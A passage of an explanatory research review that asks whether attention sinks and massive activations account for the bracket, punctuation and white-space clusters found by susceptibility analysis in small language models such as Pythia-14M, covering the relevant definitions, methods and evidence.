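# Do attention sinks and massive activations explain the delimiter groups found by susceptibility analysis?

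## Attention sinks, massive activations and susceptibilities defined

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks, spaces, line breaks) and predicts the next token. Attention heads are the parts of the network that move information from one token to another. Researchers keep finding that many heads in trained transformers put most of their attention on tokens that carry little meaning, such as the first token of the text, a full stop or a newline. This is called an attention sink. Some of these tokens also have internal values thousands of times larger than the rest, which are called massive activations.

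A separate line of work measures susceptibilities, each of which describes how one attention head responds when a particular continuation of a particular text becomes slightly more common in the training data. Continuations that draw similar responses from all the heads fall into groups, and some of these groups consist mainly of brackets, punctuation, spaces or newlines. For most of these delimiter groups, nobody has identified a circuit (a set of components whose joint computation would account for the group). Attention sinks and massive activations also often occur on delimiters, so one hypothesis, the sink explanation, is that the groups exist because of sinks or massive activations. No published study appears to have tested it directly.

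The answer matters because susceptibility analysis finds groups without researchers first choosing a behaviour to study. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that reverse-engineers trained networks, usually starts from a behaviour. A researcher picks a task such as closing brackets, looks for the heads that carry it out, and checks the result by removing them. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) points out that this work is done by hand, one task and one training checkpoint at a time. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) applied susceptibility analysis to Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters, and obtained 510 clusters.

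The drawback is that susceptibility analysis doesn't explain the clusters it finds. Susceptibilities belong to a family of methods that study how the model's error changes as its weights move, and Ji and colleagues observe that such measurements cannot by themselves show which computation they reflect. Gordon and colleagues tie their clusters to patterns in the data, not to named circuits. A group of closing brackets could come from heads that match brackets, or it could be a by-product of how heads dispose of surplus attention. Until someone can tell which, the group is of little use for finding out what the model has learned to do.

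### Attention and the softmax

A transformer stores one vector, a list of numbers, for each token position. Each layer uses these vectors to compute an update for each one and adds it, so the vector at any layer is the sum of the token's initial embedding and all the updates so far. This running sum is the residual stream. Researchers also call the vector at a given layer a hidden state, and a single number in it an activation.

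Attention heads make the update at one position depend on other positions. Phuong and Hutter (2022), in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, write the procedure out step by step. A head multiplies the vector at each position by learned matrices and so obtains three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. The query at position i and the key at position j together give an attention logit, a score that is high when the two vectors point in similar directions:

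sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors. The softmax function then turns the logits into attention weights:

Aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ), for j ≤ i, with the sum running over m = 1, …, i

The head's output at position i starts as the weighted average of the values, Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ. The head multiplies this by one more matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. The condition j ≤ i is the causal mask, which lets a position attend only to itself and to earlier positions. Otherwise the model could read off the token it has to predict.

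The softmax divides by the total, so the weights at each position add up to one. Suppose a query can see ten tokens, one with a logit of 4 and nine with a logit of 0. Since exp(4) is about 54.6 and exp(0) is 1, the denominator is 63.6. The first token takes 54.6/63.6, or 86% of the attention, and each of the others takes 1.6%. Removing the first token raises each of the other nine to 11%, although their logits haven't changed.

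Softmax attention depends only on the differences between logits. One token with a logit of 0 and nine with logits of −4 would divide the attention exactly as before, so giving every token a low logit does not switch a head off. A token can switch the head off, or nearly, if it draws the attention and has a value vector close to zero. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) contrasts the ordinary softmax with a variant that adds 1 to the denominator. With nine logits of −4 and no tenth token, the attention weights in this variant add up to only 14%. The effect is the same as adding a token whose key and value are all zeros, which would take the other 86% and contribute nothing to the output.

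### Sinks and massive activations

Xiao and colleagues coined the term attention sink for a token that draws heavy attention largely regardless of its meaning. They wanted language models to run on endless text while keeping only the keys and values of recent tokens in memory, but predictions collapsed once the first tokens dropped out. When they replaced the first four tokens with newlines, the model still attended heavily to them, and keeping the newlines in memory restored the predictions almost completely. They attribute this to the softmax, which makes attention weights sum to one, so surplus attention has to go to some token. The first tokens are the easiest ones to train for this role because nearly every later position can see them.

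An attention sink, then, is a token that receives a large share of a head's attention whatever it means. The definition involves a head as well as a token, and the same full stop can be a sink for one head and an ordinary token for its neighbour. "A large share" also needs a number. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, supply one. For a text of T tokens, they average the attention that a head gives to position k over all the positions that can see it:

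αₖ = (1 / (T − k + 1)) · Σᵢ Aᵢₖ, with i running from k to T

This is the sink score. A head counts as having a sink at position k if its score there exceeds 0.3, and the sink metric is the share of the model's heads that do. The standard text length is 64 tokens. A head that spread its attention evenly over every token it could see would give the first of 64 tokens a score of about 0.07, roughly a quarter of the threshold.

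The threshold is a convention, and Gu and colleagues acknowledge that no principle determines the best value. They chose 0.3 because it was strict and made the results depend less on text length. The metric still tends to fall as texts get longer, so figures from texts of different lengths are not comparable. It also ignores how far a head's score is from the threshold, so a head at 0.29 is not counted, while heads at 0.31 and 0.95 count equally.

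Massive activations are defined by their size rather than by attention. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) count an activation as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least or around 1,000 times the median magnitude in its hidden state. In a hidden state of LLaMA2-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta, the two largest values were 1,264 and 781, against a median of 0.4. The third largest was 51, which does not qualify. Most models do not show such a clear gap at every layer, and Sun, Chen and colleagues call their definition loose. In LLaMA2-7B, the fifth-largest value was 156.9 against a median of 0.2, so it exceeds 100 and is about 800 times the median.

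Massive activations can be confused with the "outlier features" that Dettmers and colleagues described in 2022, which are also large. A massive activation is one number at one token, whereas an outlier feature is a whole dimension of the hidden state, considered across all tokens. A dimension counts as an outlier feature if its magnitudes exceed 6.0 in more than 25% of layers and at more than 6% of tokens, on more than 90 of 100 texts. Sun and colleagues applied this test to the two LLaMA2 models and found 10 outlier features in the smaller and 25 in the larger. None of them coincided with a dimension that held massive activations.

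It is less settled how closely massive activations and sinks are linked. They often occur at the same tokens, and *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes the large value as "the massive activation that carries" the sink. But in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) trained models with a different arrangement of the normalization steps, which rescale the hidden state before it enters a layer. This suppressed the massive activations while the sinks remained. The sink explanation is therefore two hypotheses, one about where attention goes and one about extreme values, and evidence for one does not automatically support the other.

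### Susceptibilities

Attention sinks and massive activations both appear in a single pass of text through a model with fixed weights. A susceptibility concerns what happens when the weights change. It is defined using the loss, the usual measure of prediction error. If the model has read a context x and gives probability p to the token y that actually follows, called the target, the loss on that pair is −log p, which is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for a probability of 1%.

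Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, define a susceptibility as a rate of change. Give one kind of data slightly more weight in the training distribution, and the weight settings that fit the data well shift a little. The susceptibility measures how far a chosen quantity shifts with them. By a standard argument from statistical physics this response equals a covariance under the original, unshifted data, so nobody has to retrain the model. For a single pair of context and target, the result is the per-token susceptibility:

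χ = −Cov[ φ(w), ℓ(w) − L(w) ]

Here w is the model's weights, ℓ(w) is the loss on the one pair, and L(w) is the average loss over all the data. The component observable is φ(w). For an attention head, it is the rise in average loss when that head's weights move away from their trained values and all other weights stay fixed.

Suppose three small random changes to a head's weights raise the average loss by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Under the same changes, the loss on a certain closing bracket exceeds the average loss by 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5. The two series rise together, with a covariance of about 0.017, so the head's susceptibility for this bracket is about −0.017. If the second series were reversed, to 1.5, 1.1 and 1.0, the susceptibility would be about +0.017.

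A covariance needs a probability distribution, and so a rule for which random changes to draw and how often. Baker and colleagues use a localized posterior, which gives each weight setting a probability proportional to

exp( −nβ·L(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖² )

where w* is the trained setting. The first term makes settings with a high loss rare, and nβ controls how sharply. The second makes settings far from w* rare, and γ controls how tight the leash is. Ji and colleagues compare the procedure to dropping marbles near the bottom of a valley and noting how high each comes to rest.

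A network with millions of weights has too many possible settings to enumerate, so the researchers sample them using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Like a step of ordinary training, each SGLD step estimates the slope of the loss on a small batch of text and moves the weights slightly downhill. It then pulls the weights back towards w* and adds random noise, which keeps them moving around the valley instead of settling at its lowest point. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes the susceptibility estimator as the empirical covariance of these sampled settings.

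In practice, Baker and colleagues take the product of φ and the target's excess loss from draws in which only the chosen head's weights vary, and the average excess loss from draws in which all the weights vary. Their model is attention-only, with 3 million parameters and two layers of eight heads each. For the per-token values they ran four chains of 100 draws, with nβ at 30, γ at 300 and batches of 16 texts. Each text was 1,024 tokens long and began with a start token (BOS), which this model saw at the beginning of every training sequence. The standard sink metric uses 64 tokens, so it would describe much shorter inputs than those used to compute the susceptibilities.

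If a susceptibility is negative, changes to the head that hurt the model overall also tend to make the target less likely. This is consistent with the head helping to predict the target, and Baker and colleagues say that the head *expresses* the continuation. If the susceptibility is positive, the harmful changes tend to make the target more likely, which is consistent with the head lowering the target's probability, and they say that the head *suppresses* the continuation. Before interpreting the signs, they subtract each head's mean susceptibility over all sampled pairs of context and target, so expression and suppression are relative to the average pair.

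These words suggest a more direct measurement than the method provides. A common way to learn what a head does is ablation, which means switching the head off and measuring how the loss changes. Baker and colleagues found that per-token susceptibilities hardly correlate with this change or with the loss itself, which they take as a sign that susceptibilities carry information of their own. A strongly negative susceptibility therefore doesn't show that the prediction would fail without the head. It also doesn't show what further training would do. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) distinguishes the response, which is an average over a distribution around the current weights, from the behaviour of a network whose training continues.

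Sampling is the weakest part of the method. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of the SGLD settings on the estimates is poorly understood and that successive draws are correlated. Ji and colleagues report a worse problem in Pythia-1B. At the usual settings, the draws moved each weight by several times its own size and changed the model's predictions. A pull toward the original weights strong enough to preserve the predictions left draws that reflected little except that pull. They were estimating a related quantity in a model over 300 times larger, so the finding does not carry over directly to the 3-million-parameter model. But it does show that the assumption of small weight changes needs checking in each case.

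Each head gives one number for each pair of context and target. A pair's numbers across all heads form its susceptibility vector, which has 16 entries in the 3-million-parameter model. Two pairs have nearby vectors if the heads express and suppress them in similar proportions, and a group in susceptibility space is a set of pairs whose vectors are close together.

### Targets and the tokens already read

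The members of such a group are pairs, but researchers label the group by its targets, the tokens to be predicted. In a delimiter group, the targets are mostly brackets, punctuation marks, spaces or newlines. A sink is a token that the model has already read. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025), which maps susceptibility vectors over the course of training, notes in passing that the transformer does not receive the target y as an input, a point that is central to the sink explanation.

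This example uses the tokens `f ( x )` followed by a newline, without the start token. The table shows the closing bracket's role in each successive prediction.

| Target | Context already read | Where the model computes the prediction | Can the closing bracket draw attention? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(` | `f` | at `f` | No |
| `x` | `f (` | at `(` | No |
| `)` | `f ( x` | at `x` | No |
| newline | `f ( x )` | at `)` | Yes, from its own position |
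| the token after the newline | `f ( x )` newline | at the newline | Yes, from its own position and the newline |

When the closing bracket is the target, its query, key and value play no part in the prediction. The model makes that prediction at the position of `x`, using only `f`, `(` and `x`. In training and in susceptibility studies, the whole sequence passes through the network at once, including the bracket, but the causal mask lets only the bracket's own position and later ones attend to it. If `)` were a sink or carried a massive activation, the direct effect would be on the prediction of the newline and whatever comes after it.

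After `f ( x`, the text might continue with a closing bracket or a comma. Both continuations share one context, so the queries, keys and attention weights behind the two predictions are identical, including the weight on any sink. The susceptibilities of the two targets can still differ, because a change to a head's weights may raise the probability of one and lower that of the other. A sink on the closing bracket or the comma cannot cause this difference, since neither token is in the context yet. A sink earlier in the context, on the start token or the opening bracket, could still affect both susceptibilities.

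The distinction is easy to miss with white space. In a run of spaces that indents a line of code, both the target and the last token of the context are spaces. A group of space targets and a sink on a space can therefore appear at adjacent positions in the same text, and anyone who looks only at the kind of token will mistake them for one phenomenon. To link them, a study has to record where the heads attend while the model predicts the next space, and compare that with where they attend when the context ends differently.

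## Delimiter groups found in susceptibility studies

Researchers at Timaeus have mapped the susceptibility vectors of several small language models. Baker and colleagues and Wang and colleagues studied the same two-layer model with 3 million parameters. Gordon and colleagues then studied Pythia-14M and checked their results in five larger models. All the text came from the Pile, a public collection of web pages, code, scientific papers, court opinions and emails, so brackets, punctuation and white space appear in many roles.

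### Two meanings of "delimiter"

Baker and colleagues sort targets into six patterns, and a target can belong to more than one. A word start is a space followed by letters. A word end is a run of letters just before a space, bracket or punctuation mark, and a word part is any other run of letters. An induction pattern is an uncommon pair of tokens that occurred earlier in the text. Spacing covers spaces, tabs and newlines. A right delimiter is a closing bracket or a token that contains one, such as `);`.

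Wang and colleagues widened this last pattern to "delimiter", which also includes opening brackets, and added separate patterns for numbers and formatting. They count full stops and commas as formatting. In work on attention sinks, by contrast, "delimiter" usually means a full stop or a newline.

| Token | Label in the susceptibility studies | A "delimiter" in work on sinks? |
|---|---|---|
| `)`, `]`, `);` | right delimiter, later delimiter | Not usually |
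| `.` | formatting | Yes |
| newline | spacing | Yes |
| space, tab | spacing | Not usually |

The claims that delimiters are sinks and that delimiters form a group in susceptibility space can therefore both be true, even if they refer to entirely different tokens. A delimiter group in the wide sense can come from any row of the table, and evidence about one row doesn't carry over to another. For instance, a finding that full stops attract attention has no direct bearing on the group that Wang and colleagues label "delimiter".

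### Brackets and white space in the 3-million-parameter model

Baker and colleagues drew 20,000 pairs of context and target at random from each of their datasets. For each layer of the model, they built a table of susceptibilities with one row per pair and one column per head, and standardized the columns so that no head dominated. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the rows differ most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on.

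The first component explains 95.34% of the variance in layer 0 and 99.14% in layer 1, so the responses of heads within each layer are very strongly correlated. If every pair of heads in a layer were equally correlated, the correlation would be about 0.95 in layer 0 and 0.99 in layer 1.

Word endings, induction patterns and right delimiters are broadly positive on this component, while word starts and spaces are broadly negative. Baker and colleagues interpret it as word segmentation, meaning that the model has learned where words begin and end. The component accounts for nearly all the variation, and closing brackets and spaces have opposite signs on it. A sink mechanism that affected all delimiter targets in the same way could not produce this difference.

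Differences between heads can account for at most the remaining 4.66% of the variance in layer 0 and 0.86% in layer 1. Even a small part of that remainder can be informative. The second component, which explains 1.83% and 0.39%, separates word endings from induction patterns and also separates the heads. The five heads with positive loadings are exactly those that earlier work had identified as the induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence by looking up what followed it the first time. The same split appeared in four separately trained copies of the model. This direction in susceptibility space therefore corresponds to a circuit that researchers had already found by other means, and ideally there would be a similar match for the delimiter groups.

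The third component is the one most closely associated with brackets. It explains only 0.73% of the variance in layer 0 and 0.11% in layer 1, but these are about a sixth and an eighth of the variance left after the first component. Right delimiters have markedly negative values on it in both layers, and earlier ablations had linked three of its five heads with positive loadings to bracket matching. Baker and colleagues are cautious about this link, which they consider less clear than the one between the second component and the induction circuit. The third component also includes other patterns, which differ between the layers.

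Susceptibilities are almost uncorrelated with loss, which is evidence against the explanation that brackets and spaces group together merely because they are easy to predict. However, a correlation measured over all targets could miss one that holds among brackets alone. Baker and colleagues also found that the same target can have a positive susceptibility in one context and a negative one in another, and that susceptibilities tend to rise with context length, especially for some heads in layer 1. A pair's position therefore depends on both the content and the length of the context.

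Wang and colleagues took all 16 heads together and mapped the vectors with UMAP, a technique that places points from a high-dimensional space in two or three dimensions and tries to keep near neighbours close. UMAP does not preserve the overall layout, and it tends to show dense and sparse regions as equally crowded. Wang and colleagues therefore rely only on large-scale features that reflect which points are close together in the original space.

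At the end of training, the map is long and thin because the first component, now computed over both layers, explains 95.19% of the variance. When the map is coloured by pattern, it shows bands, with word ends along one side, induction patterns along the other, and brackets in a region near one end. Wang and colleagues suggest that different but overlapping sets of heads are involved in expressing or suppressing each pattern. That would produce such bands, but the map doesn't show which heads they are or what they attend to.

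The two studies disagree about which end the brackets occupy. Baker and colleagues put closing brackets on the positive side, where the heads broadly suppress the target. Wang and colleagues put the delimiter region at the end where the heads broadly express it. Their category is wider and includes opening brackets, which might explain the difference. But they may also have made a slip in the description, because they put word starts towards one end of the map and then, when describing how the map changed during training, towards the other. An argument about sinks should not depend on the sign of the bracket group until someone has resolved this disagreement.

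The evidence for the layout is stronger. Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis on three more copies of the model, each with a different random initialization and training data order. The same kinds of target appeared in the same parts of the map, so a delimiter group is not an accident of one training run. But all four copies share an architecture, tokenizer and training data, and any of these could still be the cause.

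### The spacing fin

Some white-space targets form a projection that stands apart from the body of the map. Wang and colleagues call it the spacing fin and describe it as "dedicated to counting space tokens". Nobody had noticed this structure before, although several studies had examined the same model.

A sink explanation looks most plausible for the fin, because in a run of spaces the last token read is itself a space. But if the counting description is right, a target's position in the fin should depend on how many spaces precede it. A sink explanation would then have to show how attention to the sink changes with each additional space, not just that some space in the context attracts attention.

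The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, probably contributes to the fin as well. The 3-million-parameter model uses a version of the GPT-2 tokenizer with the vocabulary cut from 50,000 tokens to 5,000. As a result, many spaces that would be joined to the following word under a larger vocabulary become separate tokens. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this partly explains why spaces matter so much in their results.

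Pythia's tokenizer, by contrast, has dedicated tokens for runs of up to 24 spaces. Pythia-14M can predict an eight-space indentation as a single token, whereas a model with one token per space has to keep predicting spaces and then stop. Gordon and colleagues find clusters for indentations of 4, 8, 16 and 24 spaces. The text in these clusters is similar to what one would expect in the fin, but the model has to choose the right width at once. An explanation of the fin may therefore not apply to these clusters, and vice versa.

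### How Pythia-14M's clusters are made

In a poster at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Gordon and colleagues wanted to find groups without relying on looking at a map. They sampled 60,000 pairs from each of 13 parts of the Pile, 780,000 in all, and computed a susceptibility vector for each pair. They set nβ to 3, instead of the 30 used for the smaller model, so the loss constrained the sampled weights less. They also used a modified form of SGLD that adapts the step size to each weight, but kept the other main settings the same.

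They standardized the columns, as Baker and colleagues had done, and then also shifted each row to a mean of zero. The second step changes which pairs count as neighbours. In a model with three heads, for example, one pair might have the standardized values 2.1, 1.9 and 2.0, and another −1.0, −1.2 and −1.1. All the heads suppress the first target and express the second, so the two vectors are far apart. Subtracting each row's mean turns both into the same vector, with values 0.1, −0.1 and 0.0.

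The purpose is to remove the shared response, which would otherwise dominate every distance. In Pythia-14M, the first principal component explains 71% of the variance. The clusters therefore reflect differences between components, while the long axis of Wang and colleagues' map mainly reflects what the heads have in common. A sink that affected all heads in the same way might show up on that axis but not in the clusters.

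The next step links each pair to its 45 nearest neighbours, with heavier links for closer pairs. A good cluster is a set with many links inside it and few to the outside. Conductance puts a number on this:

Cond(S) = (weight of the links that leave S) / (total weight of links at the members of S)

Suppose that the links inside a set have a total weight of 40 and the links out of it a total weight of 20. Each internal link touches two members and counts twice, so the denominator is 2 × 40 + 20 = 100 and the conductance is 0.2. A set chosen at random from a large graph has a conductance close to 1, because nearly all of its links leave it. (For a set that holds more than half of the total link weight, the denominator is the total for the rest of the graph.)

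To find sets with low conductance, Gordon and colleagues pick a random pair as a seed and simulate a walk along the links, with a 0.001 probability of jumping back to the seed at each step. They rank the pairs by how often the walk visits them, and cut the ranking where the pairs above the cut have the lowest conductance. If that set contains more than 99% of the ranked pairs, the seed lay in the dense main body of the data, and they discard the whole neighbourhood. They also discard sets with fewer than 20 members. Any other set becomes a cluster, and they repeat the procedure with a new seed until less than 0.1% of the pairs remain.

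The 510 clusters have an average size of 976, so they hold roughly 64% of the pairs. Most of the remaining pairs presumably fell into the main body. A kind of target may therefore lack a cluster just because it lies among too many neighbours, even if the model responds to it.

Gordon and colleagues describe their components as attention heads, but their susceptibility vectors for Pythia-14M have 32 entries, and the model has only 24 heads (six layers of four). In all six Pythia models they studied, the number of entries equals the number of heads plus one per layer plus two. The extra entries probably correspond to the MLP blocks, which process each position separately, and the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into predictions. If so, components without attention weights could account for part of a cluster's separation, and a test of the sink explanation would need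 to examine the heads on their own.

### One token in several clusters

Many of the clusters are delimiter groups, and the same token often appears in several of them according to its role. Gordon and colleagues number the clusters from C1 to C510. This selection comes from their full list:

| Target | Role | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| `(` | After a function name, as in `f(` | C81, C95, C349 |
| `(` | Before a multiple-choice option, as in `(a)` | C241, C316 |
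| `$` | Opens a piece of mathematics in LaTeX, a typesetting language | C49 |
| `$` | Closes a piece of mathematics in LaTeX | C68 |
| `"` | Opens a quotation | C168, C174 |
| `"` | Closes a quotation | C69, C182, C372, C469 |
| `.` | Decimal point after a zero | C127 |
| `.` | Ends a statement after the name of a variable | C198 |
| `.` | Follows "U.S" | C308, C474 |
| `,` | Separates numbers in a list | C166 |
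| `,` | Separates addresses in emails from the company Enron | C154 |
| newline | After the end of a sentence | C189 |
| newline | After a closing brace in code | C162 |
| newline | At the end of a wrapped line in a legal text | C465 |

Opening brackets after `f` fall into a separate cluster from those before the first option of a multiple-choice question. The token is the same in both cases, so an explanation that refers only to the target token cannot account for the separation. Showing that brackets in general become sinks would not be enough, because a sink explanation would also have to show that the heads treat their sinks differently after a function name than after a question.

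Conversely, C182 contains several tokens that close a quotation, including a quotation mark on its own and one joined to a comma or a full stop. These tokens have the same function in the sentence, but they would not necessarily make equally good sinks.

Predicting the newlines in C465 can require more context than the last token. Court opinions in the Pile often have lines of limited width, so a newline can come in the middle of a sentence. The word before the newline doesn't predict it well, because the same word might occur anywhere in a line. To predict these newlines well, a model needs some estimate of how long the current line is. C189 is simpler because the last token shows that a sentence has ended.

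Gordon and colleagues mark a region on their UMAP map for full stops that end sentences in general language, but list no cluster for them as targets. Their full-stop clusters cover special uses such as decimals, abbreviations and mathematical statements. The missing cluster is surprising because their study has the finest divisions, and sink researchers count sentence-ending full stops as delimiters.

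There are also fewer distinctions than clusters, because C81, C95 and C349 have almost the same label, and so do C241 and C316. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the labels, and the researchers reviewed them. For 12 of the clusters, they also checked 30 random members against the label. The label fitted more than 90% of these members in seven clusters, and fewer than 75% in only one. In C316, 29 of the 30 brackets opened a multiple-choice option, and the other opened an expression in an algebra problem. The labels describe well what the members have in common, but they are not evidence of how the model being studied handles them.

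In a control experiment, Gordon and colleagues set nβ to zero, which removes the loss from the sampling rule and leaves only Gaussian noise around the trained weights. The components' responses became more alike, with 87% of the variance on the first principal component, and the number of clusters fell to 288. Opening and closing quotation marks no longer formed separate clusters. Random disturbance of the weights is therefore not enough to separate them, so an explanation of the split has to involve how the loss constrains the weights.

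### Patterns in the text as an explanation

Gordon and colleagues explain the clusters by regularities in the data, which they call modes. A mode links a type of context to a type of continuation. They prove that a pair's susceptibility vector is a weighted sum of the model's responses to the modes:

χ(x, y) = Σ sₘ(x, y) · χₘ − χ̄

Here m runs over combinations of a context pattern and a continuation pattern, and χ̄ is a constant that makes the average vector zero. The weight sₘ(x, y) measures how strongly a combination accounts for y following x. It depends only on the data, while the response χₘ depends on the model. If two targets follow their contexts for similar reasons, their weights are similar, and so are their susceptibility vectors.

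Their worked example concerns full stops. After a full stop, a text may go on with a capitalized word or with a newline. Suppose that there are three equally common contexts, all of which end in a full stop, with these probabilities:

| Continuation | Context that favours a capital | Context that favours a newline | Ambiguous context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalized word | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Newline | 0 | 1 | ½ |

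Singular value decomposition splits this table into two modes. The stronger mode (singular value about 0.71) weights both continuations equally, so it corresponds to "something that can follow a full stop". The weaker mode (about 0.58) gives them opposite signs, so it contrasts capitals with newlines. The ambiguous context has no weight in the weaker mode because it gives no information about which continuation follows.

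Pythia-14M has clusters on both sides of this contrast. C189 contains newlines after full stops, and C280 contains words such as "However" and "Therefore" after full stops. The last token read is a full stop in both cases, so the presence of a sink there cannot separate the clusters, but the difference between the continuations can.

This account is a serious rival to the sink explanation, but while it explains why the model should respond differently to the two continuations, it does not explain how the heads do so. The responses χₘ are properties of the trained network, and heads that use sinks could contribute to them. No one can compute the real modes, because that would require the true probability of every continuation in every context. Gordon and colleagues prove the formula, but it remains a hypothesis that each cluster corresponds to a dominant mode.

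### Sparse autoencoders and larger models

If the clusters are real, other methods should find some of them too. Gordon and colleagues compared them with features from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that express a model's hidden states as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. No suitable autoencoders existed for Pythia-14M, so they used autoencoders for the middle layers of Pythia-70M, each with 32,768 features.

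They ran Pythia-70M on a window of about 60 tokens around each target and looked at the features at the target's own position. They counted a feature as unusually active if its value there was at least 0.1 and in the top tenth of its values in that window. A cluster had a match if one feature was unusually active in at least 80% of up to 30 sampled cases. By this test, 259 clusters (50.8%) had a match. Most of the matching features were active on fewer than 5% of the targets in other clusters. The feature matching C95, the cluster of brackets after function names, was active in 93.3% of that cluster's cases and 4.3% of the others.

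The match rate for delimiters needs careful interpretation because the autoencoder's features describe the target token after the network has read it, whereas a susceptibility concerns the model's prediction of that token beforehand. A feature that recognizes an opening bracket after a function name would match C95 even if the model had no special way of predicting such brackets. The comparison therefore shows that the two methods draw some of the same distinctions between tokens, but does not show that they detect the same mechanism. If sinks or massive activations appeared in this comparison, they would appear in the autoencoder's features.

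The totals also include some matches that are not specific to one cluster. In the full list, the feature that matches the wrapped-line newlines of C465 also matches a cluster of phrases such as "don't" and another of hyphens in dates, so it cannot be a detector for line endings alone.

Gordon and colleagues tested whether the members of a Pythia-14M cluster remain neighbours when the susceptibilities come from a larger model. In five models with 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters, the clusters had conductances well below 1, the value for random sets. When they ran a new search for clusters in each of these models, they found between 241 and 358, most of which repeated patterns known from Pythia-14M. They suggest that sampling is harder and distances are noisier in larger models, so fewer clusters need not mean less structure.

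The delimiter groups are evidently not limited to one tiny network. But all the Pythia models share a tokenizer and training data, so patterns in the text could explain why the groups persist across models at least as well as attention sinks could. Results at 1.4 billion parameters also deserve less confidence than those at 14 million, because Ji and colleagues had sampling problems with Pythia-1B.

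### Start tokens and document boundaries

The first token of a sequence is a common attention sink, so it makes sense to look for its influence in clusters near the start of a text. At least 12 of the clusters that Gordon and colleagues list involve the end-of-text token, which separates one document from the next. This token is the target in three of them (C21, C45 and C295), where the model has to predict the end of a document, and part of the context in the other nine.

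Three of those nine are delimiter groups. C452 contains commas and full stops directly after the end-of-text token, C477 contains newlines in the same place, and C332 contains double newlines shortly after it, at the start of questions from the website Stack Exchange. When the end-of-text token is the first in the sequence, a head at its position must put all its attention on that token. A sink effect is therefore easiest to imagine in C452 and C477. But the start of a document is also a distinctive context, and a model can learn what tends to follow it without a sink.

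In the 3-million-parameter model, a sink on the start token is available to every prediction, whether the target is a word ending, a bracket or a space. Its presence alone therefore cannot explain why only some targets form a group. To explain that, the amount of attention the sink receives would have to vary with the context in a way that follows the group's boundaries.

Gordon and colleagues do not report attention weights for any of their clusters, and they do not discuss attention sinks or massive activations in the main text or appendices. Researchers could measure attention sinks and massive activations in the contexts given in the paper's cluster list.

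## Which tokens become sinks in trained models

The cluster studies do not report attention weights, so evidence about where sinks occur must come from other work. Researchers have run text through dozens of trained models and recorded which tokens have massive activations or receive heavy attention. Most of these models have more than a billion parameters, over 70 times as many as Pythia-14M, so the results may not hold for the small models in which delimiter groups were found.

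### Three patterns of location

Sun and colleagues ran 100 texts of 4,096 tokens each through their models and located the massive activations in the hidden states. They left out the start token in most experiments, so each text began with an ordinary token. Massive activations always occurred in a few fixed dimensions, but the tokens that held them differed between models:

| Tokens with massive activations | Models |
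|---|---|
| First token only | LLaMA2-13B, MPT, GPT-2 |
| First token, and the first full stop or newline | LLaMA2-7B and its chat version |
| First token, delimiters such as full stops, newlines and commas, and some words with little meaning, such as "and", "from" and "of" | LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B, Phi-2 |

In LLaMA2-7B, the hidden state for a short text contained about 40,000 values, of which at most four were massive. The largest was 2,622, more than 10,000 times the median of 0.2. The four values come from two dimensions at two tokens. In the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", these tokens are "Summer" and the first full stop. The second full stop has no massive values, although it also ends a sentence. If a text has no full stop or newline, it has only the two massive values at the first token.

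Massive activations are larger in some other models. They reached 7,100 in Mixtral-8x7B, against a median of 0.3, and exceeded 15,000 in LLaMA2-70B. In LLaMA2-70B, the digits "0" and "2" can also have massive activations, but only in certain contexts, such as dates and years. In Mixtral, the tokens with massive activations mostly come early in the text, even when it is 4,096 tokens long. Further training can also change which tokens have them. In the instruction-tuned version of Mixtral, the newline no longer has a massive activation.

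In these models, attention sinks occur at the same tokens as massive activations. In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations first appear after layer 2, and from layer 3 onwards the heads attend mostly to the two tokens that have them. The attention logits for these two tokens are slightly positive on average, while many of the others are negative, so the softmax gives the two tokens a large share of the attention.

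Among delimiters, Sun and colleagues mention full stops, newlines and commas, but not brackets or single spaces. They don't report counts for each kind of token, so brackets may still become sinks in some models, but these results don't directly support a sink explanation of the bracket group.

### Moving the start token

Whether a full stop becomes a sink can depend on what comes before it. Oh, Shin and Oh (2024), in *House of Cards*, inserted a start token at different places in a text and looked at the hidden states of Mistral-7B after layer 16:

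| Place of the start token | Tokens with massive activations |
|---|---|
| No start token | First full stop |
| Beginning of the text | Start token |
| Later than the first full stop | First full stop and start token |

The first full stop loses its massive activation when the start token is at the beginning. The full stop is the same in each case, so its identity and its role in the sentence don't determine whether it has a massive activation. The experiment also shows that the three classes are only approximate. Sun and colleagues list Mistral-7B among the models with massive activations at the first token, but in this example an ordinary first token had none and did not act as a sink.

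LLaMA2, by contrast, responds to the first position but not to the start token as such, according to Oh and colleagues. Sun and colleagues likewise found that adding a start token at the beginning did not move the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B or LLaMA2-13B, but it did move some of those in Mixtral to the start token.

This matters for the 3-million-parameter model, which was trained with a start token at the beginning of every sequence. If it resembled Mistral-7B, any massive activation would be at the start token rather than at the full stops. Testing the model without the start token might then produce a sink at a full stop, even though there was none under the conditions in which the susceptibilities were measured. The same problem could arise with Pythia-14M, because only some of its contexts contain an end-of-text token.

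### Exceptions in later models

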